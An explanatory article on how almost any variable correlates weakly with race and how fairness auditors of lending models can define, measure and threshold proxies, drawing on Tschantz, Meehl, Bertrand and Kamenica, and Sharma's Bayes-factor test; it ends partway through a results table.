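# Why weak correlation makes almost every variable a proxy for race, and how auditors can choose what to examine

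## What it means to call a variable a proxy for race

A proxy for race is a piece of information, such as a home address, that can stand in for a person's race when a decision-maker does not know it or may not use it. The term comes up wherever institutions use statistical models to sort people, for instance in lending, insurance, hiring and parole. In these settings, race is a protected attribute, meaning a trait the decision should not depend on. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, found that nearly everyone condemns using proxies to discriminate, but that they disagree about what a proxy is.

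Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will default. Its files hold each past applicant's race, zip code, income and repayment history, and whether they defaulted. The lender deletes the race column to keep race out of its decisions, then trains a model on the remaining data. Researchers call this policy "blindness" or "treatment parity". Few of them favor it, because machine learning can in effect reconstruct race from the other columns.

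Four symbols make it easier to see how this happens:

- T is race, the target that a proxy might reveal.
- P is the possible proxy, here zip code.
- Y is the outcome the lender wants to predict, here default.
- Ŷ is the model's prediction of Y, here an estimated risk of default.

P may be one variable (a single-variable proxy) or several taken together (a combination proxy). Each variable in a combination can look harmless alone.

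This example uses invented numbers and leaves aside income and repayment history. The lender has 1,000 past applicants in each of two zip codes. In the northern one, 900 are white and 100 are Black; in the southern one, 200 are white and 800 are Black. 5% of the white borrowers and 10% of the Black borrowers defaulted, perhaps because of differences in family wealth, and within each group the default rate was the same in both zip codes. The overall default rate is therefore 5.5% in the north and 9% in the south, and a model that uses only zip code will predict exactly those rates. They differ only because the two zip codes have different racial makeups.

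Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 7%, and the next 2,000 applicants resemble the last 2,000. It will refuse 800 of the 900 Black applicants (89%) and 200 of the 1,100 white applicants (18%), without a record of anyone's race. The substitution is rough, since the model treats 200 white southerners as high risks and 100 Black northerners as low risks. Deleting the race column roughly halves the gap in average predicted risk between the two groups, from 5 percentage points in a model with access to race to about 2.5, but leaves most of the gap in refusals.

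*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes the same mechanism in insurance. When an insurer removes a protected attribute, a variable that correlates with it can absorb some of its predictive power, and the attribute continues to affect prices through that variable. This can happen only if T helps to predict Y in the training data and P carries information about T. If Black and white borrowers in the example had defaulted at the same rate, the two zip codes would also have had the same default rate, and the difference between them would not have helped a model predict default.

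### Two claims that sound alike

"Zip code is a proxy for race" and "the model uses zip code as a proxy for race" are different claims that require different evidence.

The first is about capacity, meaning how well someone could infer T from P. In the invented population, guessing "white" for every northerner and "Black" for every southerner would be right for 1,700 of the 2,000 applicants, or 85%. Guessing "white" for everyone would be right for 55%. These figures describe the applicants, so they don't depend on which model the lender uses, or whether it uses one at all.

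The second claim adds influence, which is how much Ŷ changes when someone changes P. Write m for the model and x′ for the values of all its other inputs. P has influence if there are two values of it, p and p′, and some x′, for which

m(p, x′) ≠ m(p′, x′).

An auditor can test this by changing the zip code in one applicant's file and running the model again. In the example, a switch from north to south raises Ŷ by 3.5 percentage points. Comparing the average scores of real northerners and southerners would also pick up the effects of any differences in income and repayment history between the two groups. To distinguish the two, Tschantz writes Pr[Ŷ | P = p] for the predictions given to people who happen to have the value p, and Pr[Ŷ | do(P = p)] for the predictions that would result if someone set P to p.

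Either property can occur without the other. If the lender approved every applicant, zip code would still reveal race just as well but would have no influence on the decisions. A model might also rely heavily on the month of application. If people of all races apply in the same pattern through the year, the month has influence but no capacity. There is a case for the second claim only when zip code has both properties. Some definitions require more, for example that the model rely on zip code because of its link to race.

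In ordinary speech, "proxy" can refer to either capacity or influence. Tschantz suggests that this difference may explain why some writers say a feature is a proxy while others say only that it "can be" one. It also explains some arguments in which neither side addresses the other's point. For example, an auditor might show that zip code predicts race 85% of the time, which establishes capacity but shows nothing about the model. If the lender replies that its model has no race column, it has addressed neither capacity nor influence.

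### Correlation, disparate treatment and disparate impact

In the narrow sense, a correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Writers on proxies usually use the word more loosely, to mean that knowing P changes the probabilities for T. Statisticians call this association or dependence. For example, 45% of the 2,000 applicants above are Black, but among the southerners 80% are. A correlation in this sense can be strong or weak, and it implies nothing about causes.

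Disparate treatment is the US legal term for treating people differently because of a protected attribute. European law calls it direct discrimination. A lender commits it by marking down applicants because they are Black, or by marking down applicants from a particular zip code in order to target Black applicants without mentioning race.

Disparate impact is the US term for a neutral practice that harms one group more than another without adequate justification. A plaintiff need not prove intent. The Supreme Court accepted such claims for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) and later for housing. The refusal rates of 89% and 18% are an outcome disparity, a difference between racial groups in a model's decisions. Whether they also amount to disparate impact depends on the lender's justification.

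A recent rule has sharpened this distinction for American lenders. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, published the final rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) on 22 April, with effect 90 days later. It removed disparate impact from the regulation under that act. Under the new text, neutral criteria break the law only where they function as proxies for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied them intending to favour or harm people on that basis. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued over the change on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The lender in the example, which deleted race in good faith, would probably face little risk under the new text, but if its loans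 were mortgages it could still face a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act.

### Two other uses of the word

Auditors and statisticians also use "proxy" for two things that need setting aside, because neither is a P in the sense above.

One is imputed race, an estimate that an auditor makes of a person's race because nobody recorded it. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes estimates usually based on names and residential location, and identifies fair lending as the field that has used the method most prominently. Here the estimate takes the place of T, and its purpose is to detect discrimination. The confusion arises easily because the same address may be an input to both the lender's model and the auditor's estimate. The address is useful for the estimate because it correlates with race, which is also why it is suspect in the model.

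The other is a stand-in for the outcome, Y. A hospital looking for the patients with the greatest health need may predict their health costs instead, because it has bills but no direct measure of need. In Tschantz's running example, a parole board wants to know who will reoffend, but it has records only of who was caught and convicted, so its actuary predicts reconviction within five years. Such stand-ins can cause racial harm. In the Lenny Letter interview *Big Data Big Problems*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil supposed that police arrest Black people for smoking marijuana at four times the rate for white people, although both smoke it equally often. Anyone who then treats arrest records as a good proxy for crime will send the police back to the same places. The fault lies in what the model predicts, so it would remain even if none of the inputs were linked with race.

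### The weak definition and O'Neil's question

The simplest answer to what makes P a proxy for T uses correlation and nothing else. On the weak correlational definition, a variable is a proxy for race if it has any statistical association with race, however small. In symbols, P is a proxy for T if

Pr[T = t | P = p] ≠ Pr[T = t]

for at least one race t and one value p that occurs in the population. The condition involves no model and no outcome, and it sets no minimum size for the difference.

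Tschantz reads O'Neil as using "proxy" in roughly this way. He quotes a 2016 interview with her, "When Not to Trust the Algorithm", on the *Harvard Business Review*'s IdeaCast podcast. She imagines people who have agreed to leave race out of a model and are wondering about zip code, which "of course is a proxy for race in our segregated society". Once they admit that zip code is as good as race, she says, they also face the question "how do we choose our attributes?", because "there are so many proxies to race".

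In 99% Invisible's *The Age of the Algorithm*, an episode on the scores that judges consult in setting bail and sentences, O'Neil also called many of the items on the underlying questionnaires "basically proxies for race and class". The items included whether a person grew up in a high-crime neighbourhood and whether a relative had been to prison. She was speaking in interviews both times and not offering a definition, so her remarks are better evidence of how people talk than of a worked-out position. Her two statements about zip code even imply different standards, since "as good as race" suggests a very strong association and "so many proxies" suggests that a much weaker one is enough.

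Still, her question is a fair one for anyone who holds the weak definition. Most variables correlate with race at least slightly, so an auditor would find proxies in this sense in nearly every column, and a rule against them would leave a lender with almost nothing to use. We can call this the generality problem. O'Neil evidently saw it and kept using the word "proxy". Tschantz concludes that we shouldn't assume no one uses the weak definition just because it covers almost any two interesting variables.

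### What Tschantz set out to do

Tschantz, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, presented his paper at FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. He wanted to collect the meanings earlier authors had given to "proxy" and "proxy discrimination" and express them all in one framework. He mostly covered what scientific methods can establish (associations, causes and effects), with some attention to intentions, and left it to others to decide which attributes society should protect.

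Tschantz broke the definitions into seven recurring elements. Four each relate two of the quantities T, P and Ŷ, and the other three describe one such relationship causing or preventing another. The table lists them all, using "influence" for what he calls proxy use and "outcome disparity" for what he calls bottom line impact.

| Element | What has to hold | In the invented lending example |
|---|---|---|
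| Capacity | P correlates with T | Zip code predicts race 85% of the time |
| Influence | P helps to determine Ŷ | Changing the zip code moves predicted risk by 3.5 points |
| Target unused | The model does not use T | The lender deleted race |
| Outcome disparity | Ŷ correlates with T | Black applicants have higher predicted risk on average |
| Consequential use | The influence of P produces the outcome disparity | Without zip code, everyone would have the same predicted risk |
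| Substitution | The absence of T leads the model to use P | Given race, the model would have no need of zip code |
| Capacity-induced use | The correlation between P and T leads the model to use P | If both zip codes had the same racial mix, the model would ignore them |

The invented lender has all seven elements, a combination that Tschantz says might be considered the quintessential case of proxy discrimination. In most real cases, some elements hold, some fail and several hold only weakly, and the definitions he surveyed differ on which elements count. The weak correlational definition requires only the element in the first row. Others combine capacity with influence, or require that the one explain the other.

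Tschantz found no set of elements clearly necessary and sufficient for being a proxy, so he treats it as a matter of degree. The more elements hold, and the more strongly, the better the case for using the term. He does not dismiss weak correlates, because a decision-maker can often use them to discriminate. But he warns that capacity can be measured in enough ways that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and flag a great many features. He advises auditors to start with either the variables that have the most capacity or those that also show other elements in the table.

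## Why almost every variable correlates with race

Under the weak correlational definition, a variable is a proxy for race unless its association with race is exactly zero. In the United States, race is correlated with where people live, what their families own, where they went to school and what happened to their parents and grandparents. Anything those circumstances affect will have some association with race, and they affect most of what a lender or an employer records. O'Neil's complaint that there are "so many proxies to race" follows from the definition and these correlations.

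### Why zero is the exception

A yes/no variable, such as whether a loan applicant commutes by bus, is independent of race only if exactly the same share of every racial group answers yes. An exact match is unlikely because the shares can differ by any amount. A variable with 20 possible values is even less likely to be independent of race, because 19 separate shares have to match across groups (the twentieth then matches automatically).

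Sometimes the group sizes make it impossible for a variable to be equally common in both groups. The invented lender has 1,100 white and 900 Black applicants, so the same share of each group can commute by bus only if the total number of bus commuters is a multiple of 20. If 801 applicants commute by bus, the shares must differ, and commuting by bus is a proxy for race on the weak definition, regardless of why those applicants take the bus.

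An accident like that doesn't matter, and someone who holds the weak definition could reply that they mean an association in the wider population, not in one lender's files. The causal half of the argument still applies to that version of the definition. Suppose that 30% of people in the northern zip code and 50% in the southern one commute by bus, and that within each zip code Black and white residents do so equally often. Bus commuting is then connected with race only through address. Even so, about 48% of the Black applicants and 34% of the white applicants will commute by bus, because most of the Black applicants live in the south.

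When two variables are linked only through a third, their correlation is the product of their correlations with that third variable. In this example, race and bus commuting are linked only through zip code. Race and zip code correlate at 0.70, and zip code and bus commuting at 0.20, so race and bus commuting correlate at 0.14. If owning a raincoat correlates with bus commuting at 0.10 and has no other link with race, it correlates with race at 0.014. Each further step weakens the correlation but doesn't reduce it to zero.

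A zero could still arise if a second chain of causes ran the opposite way with exactly the same strength. The psychologist Paul Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, explained why we shouldn't expect this. His example was whether men and women in Minnesota would have exactly the same average score on some arbitrary trait, such as skill at naming colors. He wrote a person's score as a sum,

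b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₘXₘ,

where each X is one of the many genetic or environmental causes of the trait and each b is the weight of that cause. For the two averages to be equal, every X would need the same average and every b the same value in both sexes, or else all the differences would have to cancel out exactly. Meehl thought that this "simply would never happen".

The argument also applies to race, as long as some causes differ between racial groups. Differences in neighborhood and family wealth are enough, so the argument requires no assumption about genes.

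### Why significance does not shorten the list

An auditor might hope to get rid of the trivial associations by keeping only those that are statistically significant. A correlation is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time when the true correlation is zero. With n people, chance produces correlations that typically stray from zero by about 1/√n, and 95% of them fall within 1.96 times that distance. A correlation r is therefore significant once

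|r| > 1.96/√n.

The table shows how the cutoff falls as the sample grows, for two racial groups of equal size and a trait that half of all people have. In this case, r is the difference between the proportions of the two groups that have the trait.

| People in the data | Smallest significant correlation | Share of each group with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.196 | 59.8% and 40.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 53.1% and 46.9% |
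| 10,000 | 0.020 | 51.0% and 49.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 50.3% and 49.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 50.1% and 49.9% |

Someone who used the trait in the 100,000 row to guess people's race would be right 50.3% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip, yet the trait still passes the test. *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* (2017) traces the problem to how researchers compute test statistics. They typically divide the difference between two groups by the variability of the data, then multiply by a function of the sample size, so a big enough sample will make any difference significant, however small.

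Statistical significance measures how sure we can be that an association isn't zero, but an auditor wants to know how much a variable reveals about race. Suppose a variable correlates with race at 0.03 among both a credit union's 1,000 members and a bank's million customers. If the auditors use significance to identify proxies, the bank's auditor will report the variable and the credit union's auditor probably won't. A company could even shorten its list of proxies by giving its auditor less data.

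### Meehl's crud factor

Meehl used the term "crud factor" for the observation that in the social sciences "everything correlates to some extent with everything else". He was worried about psychological theories rather than discrimination. Many of these theories predict only that two things will be related, and even a false theory will usually get that right if the sample is large.

He illustrated it with a survey that he and his colleague David Lykken had explored but never published. In 1966 a University of Minnesota testing program gave 57,000 high school seniors a questionnaire about their families, schools, plans and hobbies. Meehl and Lykken cross-tabulated 15 variables, which makes 105 pairs, and found a significant association in every pair. They then split the hobbies and school clubs into separate yes/no items, which gave 45 variables and 990 pairs. This time 92% of the pairs were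 significant. If none of the variables had really been related, about 5% of the pairs would have been significant by chance. The median variable had significant associations with 41 of the other 44.

Race is not among the variables that Meehl names, so his survey applies to race only by analogy. The closest comparison may be with sex, which also divides people into large groups whose lives differ in many ways. Psychologists had given 550 true/false statements from the MMPI, a personality test, to about 25,000 men and 25,000 women at the Mayo Clinic. The sexes differed significantly on 507 of them. These included unsurprising statements such as "I like to cook", but also statements about whether a person's hands and feet are usually warm enough and whether Lincoln was greater than Washington. The gaps ran from a few percentage points to more than 30.

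Meehl also compared teenage students from four branches of the Lutheran church in the same state. In one branch, 67% sang or played an instrument, compared with 58% in another. Most of the other variables also differed significantly between the branches. If groups this similar differ on most variables, there is little reason to expect racial groups that differ in wealth, schooling and neighborhood to match.

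Meehl stressed that these associations were "facts about the world", not sampling errors, and that each had a true, though often complicated, explanation. An auditor therefore can't dismiss a weak correlate of race as noise, because it may well be an indirect consequence of segregation or unequal wealth.

### How large is it?

Counting significant pairs doesn't measure how strong the associations are. Meehl rejected the idea that they are all negligible, noting that the clinical scales of the MMPI typically correlate with one another at 0.35 to 0.40. He also worked through a hypothetical case in which the average correlation between any two variables was 0.30. A psychologist who picked a theory at random, along with two variables unrelated to it, and ran the test on two groups of 37 people would then "confirm" the theory about one time in three. But Meehl conceded that no one, including him,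 had accurate information on the size of the average correlation.

Later work suggests that 0.30 is much too high for an arbitrary pair. Owens, Potter and colleagues correlated 161 variables from a study of 11,875 American children aged 9 and 10 in *Recalibrating expectations about effect size* (2021). The variables covered mental health, personality, family life, cognitive tests and demographic facts. Ignoring sign, the median correlation across the 12,880 pairs was 0.03, a quarter of the pairs were at 0.01 or below, and only a tenth were above 0.14. If two groups are the same size and half of all people in them have a trait, a correlation of 0.03 means that 51.5% of one group and 48.5% of the other have it.

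Part of the gap between these figures and Meehl's comes from his choice of examples. The MMPI scales all belong to one questionnaire, and people's habits in answering a questionnaire make its scales correlate, as Meehl acknowledged. Owens and colleagues found the same effect. The top tenth of correlations were above 0.38 for pairs of scales from the same instrument and above 0.13 for pairs from different instruments.

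Their results are also evidence against taking "everything correlates with everything" literally. Most of the correlations drew on more than 10,000 children, and in a sample that size, a correlation below about 0.02 can't be distinguished from zero. At least a quarter of the pairs were below that. Those pairs may have tiny real associations or none.

But race probably has stronger correlations than the median pair of variables. Meehl observed that demographic factors, especially socioeconomic status, correlate "quite respectably" with a wide variety of traits. When Owens and colleagues controlled for the child's age, sex and race, the parents' income, education and marital status, and the research site, the median correlation fell from 0.03 to 0.02, and the cutoff for the top tenth fell from 0.14 to 0.10. So some of the background correlation is due to these kinds of factors, but the calculation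 doesn't separate the part due to race.

Published studies report stronger correlations. In one of the samples in *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* (2022), the middle 95% of correlations lay between 0 and 0.64, and even among the nonsignificant ones they reached 0.21. But psychologists mostly choose variables they expect to be related, and journals prefer strong results, so the correlations in a lender's database are likely to be closer to those in the children's data.

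Researchers have also disagreed about how to use the idea. *Crud (Re)Defined* (Orben and Lakens, 2020) reviewed its history and found that researchers often invoke the crud factor to discount effects that are statistically significant but minute, treating "crud" as a synonym for "too small to matter". *The regression trap* (2023) instead uses a definition from Orben and Lakens in which causal structures connect all the variables in a dataset and so produce real correlations between them. This definition doesn't specify how large those correlations are or whether they matter.

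Weak correlations may still matter. Owens and colleagues cite the psychologists Funder and Ozer, who argue that an effect as small as 0.05 can accumulate over time. A lender applies the same model to every applicant, so a slight disadvantage for one group recurs with every decision. Several weak correlates together can also reveal much more about race than any of them does alone. But a correlation of 0.03 is ordinary, so an auditor who searches for correlates that strong may get back half the database.

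### Guessing race from shopping and television

The economists Bertrand and Kamenica provide better evidence about race itself in *Coming apart?* (2020, with a later version in the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* in 2023). They studied whether American social groups were growing further apart culturally, and measured the distance between two groups by how accurately a computer could guess which one a person belonged to from what the person watched, bought or believed. When the groups are white and non-white Americans, this accuracy measures capacity.

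Bertrand and Kamenica relied mainly on a market research survey that ran every year from 1992 to 2016. Each year, between 15,000 and 22,000 adults aged 20 to 64 answered several thousand yes/no questions. Bertrand and Kamenica used roughly 900 to 1,100 questions a year on magazines, television shows and films, and 7,200 to 9,400 on products and brands. For each year they drew a sample of 4,150 people, half white and half not, so that guessing at random whether a person was white would be right 50% of the time.

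They trained their model on 70% of the sample and tested it on the other 30%. The model combined three standard methods: a regression that shrinks the weight of uninformative variables, a decision tree that sorts people by one question after another, and a random forest that averages many such trees. They repeated the procedure with fresh samples and averaged the results. Using all the product and brand answers, the model predicted race correctly about 79% of the time in 1992 and about 87% in 2016.

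They also ranked the items by how well each one predicted race on its own. The table gives the best item of each kind from the years they list.

| Kind of item | Best single item | Group it points to | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine | Read *Ebony* (2002) | Non-white | 72.0% |
| Product | Owned expensive sports or recreation equipment (2004) | White | 65.5% |
| Television | Watched the 2002 Winter Olympics (2004) | White | 61.1% |
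| Brand | Used Scotch Magic tape (2004) | White | 60.3% |
| Film | Saw *Walk the Line* (2007) | White | 55.7% |

*Ebony*, a magazine for Black readers, predictably came near the top. The household predictors are harder to foresee. Owning a pet pointed to a white respondent in all three of the years listed, with 63% to 65% of guesses correct. In 2016 the most predictive product was a battery flashlight, at 64.1%, which an auditor listing suspicious variables by intuition would probably leave out.

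When the two groups are the same size and the item is yes/no, the share of correct guesses is 50% plus half the gap between the groups. The 2016 figure of 63.2% for pets therefore means that pet ownership differed by about 26 percentage points between the groups. Bertrand and Kamenica suggest that pet ownership might simply reflect living in the suburbs, which they couldn't check with their data, and that some other items, such as washing machines, may reflect income. Both explanations match the causal argument, which predicts correlations through residence and wealth.

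A few of the items suggest that a variable can also correlate with race because of how it was recorded, even if the thing it is supposed to measure does not. In 1992, owning a refrigerator predicted race 61.8% of the time, which implies a gap of nearly 24 points in reported ownership between racial groups. Almost every American home has a refrigerator, so a gap that wide is unlikely to come from differences in who has one. It may come from differences in who owns the refrigerator and who rents it with the apartment, or in who completed every item on a very long questionnaire.

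First names also give some information about race. Using California birth records, Bertrand and Kamenica could tell whether a mother was white from her baby's first name about 65% of the time for boys born in 2016 and 63% for girls. The figures peaked at around 70% in 1976.

The 87% figure is less direct evidence that almost everything correlates with race than it seems, because a few hundred items could produce it even if most of the others were useless. Bertrand and Kamenica list only the ten best items of each kind, and accuracy falls quickly within those lists. The survey asked about 83 to 97 recent films each year, and in 2016 the tenth best, *Top Five*, gave only 51.8% correct guesses, a gap of less than 4 points between white and non-white respondents. No lower-ranked film did better. "Non-white" also combines groups with very different habits, which may hide some associations with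 one of them. In evidence from actual decision-making, Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie found that nearly all algorithmic inputs correlate with race.

### Where the claim stops

A few variables may not correlate with race, but this is hard to establish from data because a small study can miss a real association. Bertrand and Kamenica also used the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of American attitudes, from which they could draw only 228 people a year for the comparison by race. In 1976, their model did slightly worse than a coin flip, guessing race correctly 48.9% of the time from answers about civil liberties, such as whether a communist should be allowed to teach. But with 228 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.13 to be significant, so a sample this size would miss quite a few real ones. By 2016, accuracy from the same questions was 58.7%. Associations can also weaken over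 time, as accuracy from views on government spending fell from 74% to 57% over the same 40 years.

A larger study can narrow the range of possible correlations around zero, but it can't show that the correlation is exactly zero. Knowing how a variable gets its values is a better reason to exempt it. Meehl exempted experiments in which the researcher controls the treatment and the attributes that people bring with them are not under study. If a lender flips a coin to decide which of two letters an applicant receives, the letter is independent of race because nothing about the applicant can affect the flip. In any one batch of applicants, the letters received by the two racial groups will still differ slightly by luck. If 1,000 variables were assigned by coin flip, about 50 would show a significant correlation with race at the 5% level, so an auditor who relied on significance would flag some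 variables that have no connection with race.

A randomly assigned variable can still easily correlate with race. Suppose the invented lender has a branch in each zip code, and each branch assigns its applicants to its own loan officers at random. The officer's name is uncorrelated with race within a branch, but across the whole company it identifies the branch, so it predicts race 85% of the time, as well as zip code does.

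Some narrow technical variables are probably uncorrelated with race even though nobody randomized them. Race has no obvious way to influence the last digit of a serially issued application number, or the fraction of a second at which a server saved the file. But other variables that sound technical may still correlate with race. The hour at which an application arrives may depend on the applicant's working day, and a phone's network may depend on price, local coverage or what the rest of the family uses. In Bertrand and Kamenica's 2016 data, the brand that best predicted race was Verizon Wireless, whose customers were more likely to be white. Guesses based on it were right 60.2% of the time. T-Mobile customers were less likely to be white, and guesses based on that network were right 55.9% of the time.

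## Measuring the association and setting a threshold

An auditor can shorten the list of proxies by setting a cutoff and examining only the variables whose association with race is at least that strong. Both the measured strength of an association and the cutoff depend on choices the auditor has to make.

### The choice of measure

The table gives the association between race and zip code for the invented lender on five common scales. All five figures come from the same 2,000 applicants.

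| Measure | What it expresses | Zip code and race |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | How often the best guess of race from zip code is right (55% without it) | 85% |
| Correlation | How closely the two vary together, from 0 to 1 if we ignore the sign | 0.70 |
| Squared correlation | The share of the variation in one that the other accounts for | 0.49 |
| AUC | The chance that a ranking by zip code puts a random Black applicant above a random white one, counting ties as half (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.85 |
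| Mutual information | How much of the uncertainty about race zip code removes, in bits, out of a possible 0.99 | 0.40 |

Calling a variable "strongly associated" with race means little without naming the measure. A cutoff of 0.5 would flag zip code if the measure is correlation, but not if it is squared correlation, which is smaller. If the measure is AUC, the same cutoff would flag nearly every variable, because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

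Scales don't all put variables in the same order, so converting one into another doesn't solve the problem. Tschantz gives the example of two continuous quantities, such as income and age. The standard measure is the Pearson correlation, but the Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order, is more suitable when there are outliers. A few very rich applicants can change the Pearson correlation a lot but hardly affect the Spearman correlation.

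Measures also differ in whether prediction must run both ways. The computer scientist Anupam Datta and colleagues require that a proxy and its target each predict the other. In Tschantz's example, a gym has separate locker rooms for men and women. The locker room a person uses is a proxy for sex under this definition, because each reveals the other. The person's locker number is not a proxy, because it reveals sex but sex doesn't reveal the number. Datta and colleagues would reply that the locker number can yield a proxy, because anyone can work out the locker room from it. Their requirement removes many variables from the list, but it also removes any variable that reveals the race of only a few people.

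### Which people, and what else the auditor knows

The size of an association also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a variable that has no association with a protected attribute worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. In this example, a company uses the variable in a hiring model that it markets worldwide, but all its customers are in the United States, mostly in Georgia and especially in Atlanta.

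A variable can be associated with race in a city but not in the state as a whole. Suppose that 60% of Black residents and 40% of white residents in Atlanta use a certain phone company, and that elsewhere in Georgia the figures are 40% and 60%. If the four groups are the same size, the correlation between being Black and using the company is 0.20 in Atlanta, −0.20 in the rest of the state, and zero in Georgia as a whole.

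Tschantz suggests that we might speak of proxies "for populations", but then we have to decide which populations matter. For a single lender, a fairly good choice is the people its model will score. They can differ from the general public. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) points out that in insurance, marketing and the choice of policies affect who becomes a customer. A company that sells one model to hundreds of employers has no equally good choice, and checking every city separately creates other problems.

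The strength of an association can also depend on other features. In Tschantz's example, the language a person speaks at home becomes much more strongly associated with being an immigrant once we know which country the home is in. If someone who speaks Portuguese at home could live anywhere, we learn little from the language about whether they are an immigrant, since most speakers live where it is the majority language. If the home is in France, we learn a lot. We could call language on its own a proxy for immigrant status, call it a proxy given the country, or say that language and country are jointly a proxy.

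Extra information can also make an association disappear. In the earlier example, commuting by bus correlated with race at 0.14 overall but at zero within either zip code. Both figures are correct. If the lender's model already includes zip code, bus commuting adds no information about race, but if the model lacks zip code, it adds a little.

An auditor who wants to hold everything else in the model fixed soon has too few people in each group to compare. Ten yes/no features divide applicants into 1,024 possible groups, which for the invented lender is about two people per group. Race will correlate with almost any variable in some of those groups by chance. The usual solution is a regression, which estimates one association across all the groups at once. But as Tschantz notes, the auditor must then choose a regression model, and a different model can give a different answer.

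Finally, the data may be a biased sample. Suppose that half of the invented lender's applicants have a guarantor, and that the share is the same for Black and white applicants in both zip codes. In the past, the lender approved every northerner but only those southerners who had a guarantor. Among approved borrowers, 90% of Black people and 55% of white people have one, so having a guarantor has a correlation of 0.35 with race in the loan records but zero among all applicants. An auditor with the loan records and a lender with the application forms could disagree about whether having a guarantor is a proxy for race. Tschantz expects such disputes when a model is trained on one sample and audited on another.

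### Proxy fishing

With this many options, an auditor can easily mistake unrelated features for proxies. Suppose an auditor tests 200 features that have no connection with race, each separately in 20 counties. At the 5% level, about 200 of these 4,000 tests will be significant by chance. Each feature has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of being significant in at least one county, so the auditor could report about 128 of the 200 features as proxies for race somewhere.

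Requiring a minimum correlation doesn't prevent false flags, and in small groups it does worse than a significance test. With 100 people per county, chance alone produces correlations larger than 0.1 about 32% of the time, so an auditor who flagged everything above 0.1 would raise about 1,270 false flags.

The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. This cuts the expected number of false flags from 200 to less than one, but with 100 people per county a correlation must then reach about 0.44 to count, so the auditor will miss most real correlations of 0.3. If there is enough data, it is better to retest the flagged features on people who were not in the first sample. Only about 10 of the 200 false flags would pass again.

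A company can also try several measures, populations and sets of controls, then report the combination that makes a variable look harmless. In both cases, the protection is for someone to settle these choices before seeing the results.

### Sharma's test

Nirek Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposed a test that settles several of these choices in advance. Sharma works for Upstart, an American company that runs an AI-based lending marketplace, and he wanted one criterion that a lender could apply to a very large number of features. He tests one racial group at a time, in four steps:

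1. Find the group's base rate, π, which is its share of all the people in the data.
2. Divide the feature into regions. For a feature with separate values, such as country of birth, each value is a region. For a number, such as income, a region might be a tenth of the people, in order of income.
3. Calculate the group's share of the people in each region, and find the region with the highest share.
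4. Flag the feature if that share is at least T, a threshold that depends on the base rate.

The result depends only on the part of the feature that reveals the most about race. Sharma's reason is that a flexible model can single out one value or narrow range and treat people with those values differently.

The result depends heavily on the size of the regions. The highest share is π when one region contains everybody and always 100% when each region contains one person. Using small regions helps find small pockets but also produces more false alarms. Because the test uses the highest of several shares, chance pushes the result upward, so Sharma recommends comparing T with the lower end of the share's margin of error.

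The threshold comes from Bayes' rule. A Bayes factor, B, is how many times more likely an observation is among members of a group than among non-members. If 40% of a group's members and 10% of everyone else live in a certain town, living there has a Bayes factor of 4. Multiplying the odds of membership beforehand by B gives the odds afterwards, and turning these back into a share gives

T = Bπ/(1 − π + Bπ).

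Sharma uses B = 19 in most of his examples. If a group makes up 20% of the population, the odds that a random person belongs to it are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 19 gives odds of 4.75, which is a share of 4.75/5.75, or 82.6%. The test therefore flags a feature only if group members make up at least 82.6% of the people in some region of it.

A simpler rule would flag any region where a group's share reaches 95%. The table shows why this treats groups of different sizes unequally.

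| Group's share of the population | Bayes factor that a fixed 95% cutoff requires | Share that B = 19 requires |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 614 | 37.0% |
| 20% | 76 | 82.6% |
| 50% | 19 | 95.0% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 98.7% |

Under the fixed cutoff, evidence about a group that makes up 3% of the population has to be about 130 times as strong as evidence about a group that makes up 80%, so an auditor who used that cutoff would find few proxies for small minorities. Sharma's rule instead fixes the strength of evidence and lets the share vary.

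At B = 19, the test clears zip code for the invented lender, even though zip code correlates with race at 0.70 and led the lender to refuse 89% of Black applicants. The southern zip code contains 89% of the Black applicants and 18% of the white ones, so living there has a Bayes factor of 4.9. The southern applicants are 80% Black, which is below the threshold of 94% for a base rate of 45%. The northern zip code doesn't reach the threshold for white applicants either. At B = 3, the threshold for the southern zip code drops to 71% and the test flags the variable.

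### What an average can hide

Sharma built his test for the opposite case, a variable that looks harmless on average but reveals race for some people. Weerts and colleagues, who study when European law treats a trait as "inextricably linked" to a protected one, describe a similar case. Where same-sex couples cannot marry, nearly every gay person's marital status is "never married", while straight people may also be married, divorced or widowed. A measure that averages over everyone will show only a limited association between marital status and sexual orientation, even though being gay almost determines a person's marital status.

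Sharma tested the point on artificial data, where he could set the true association. He generated datasets of 10,000 records, with a group that made up 20% of the population, and compared his test with five established measures. In one feature, a ramp, the group's share rose steadily as the feature increased. Another had a pocket just below the middle, covering one tenth of the range, where the group's share was high; everywhere else it was uniformly low. A third was a yes/no trait that 1% of people had. He made each feature more or less revealing by changing the Bayes factor in its most revealing region. The table shows his average results when that Bayes factor was 40.

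| Feature | Highest share found (threshold 0.826) | Correlation | AUC | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Pocket | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
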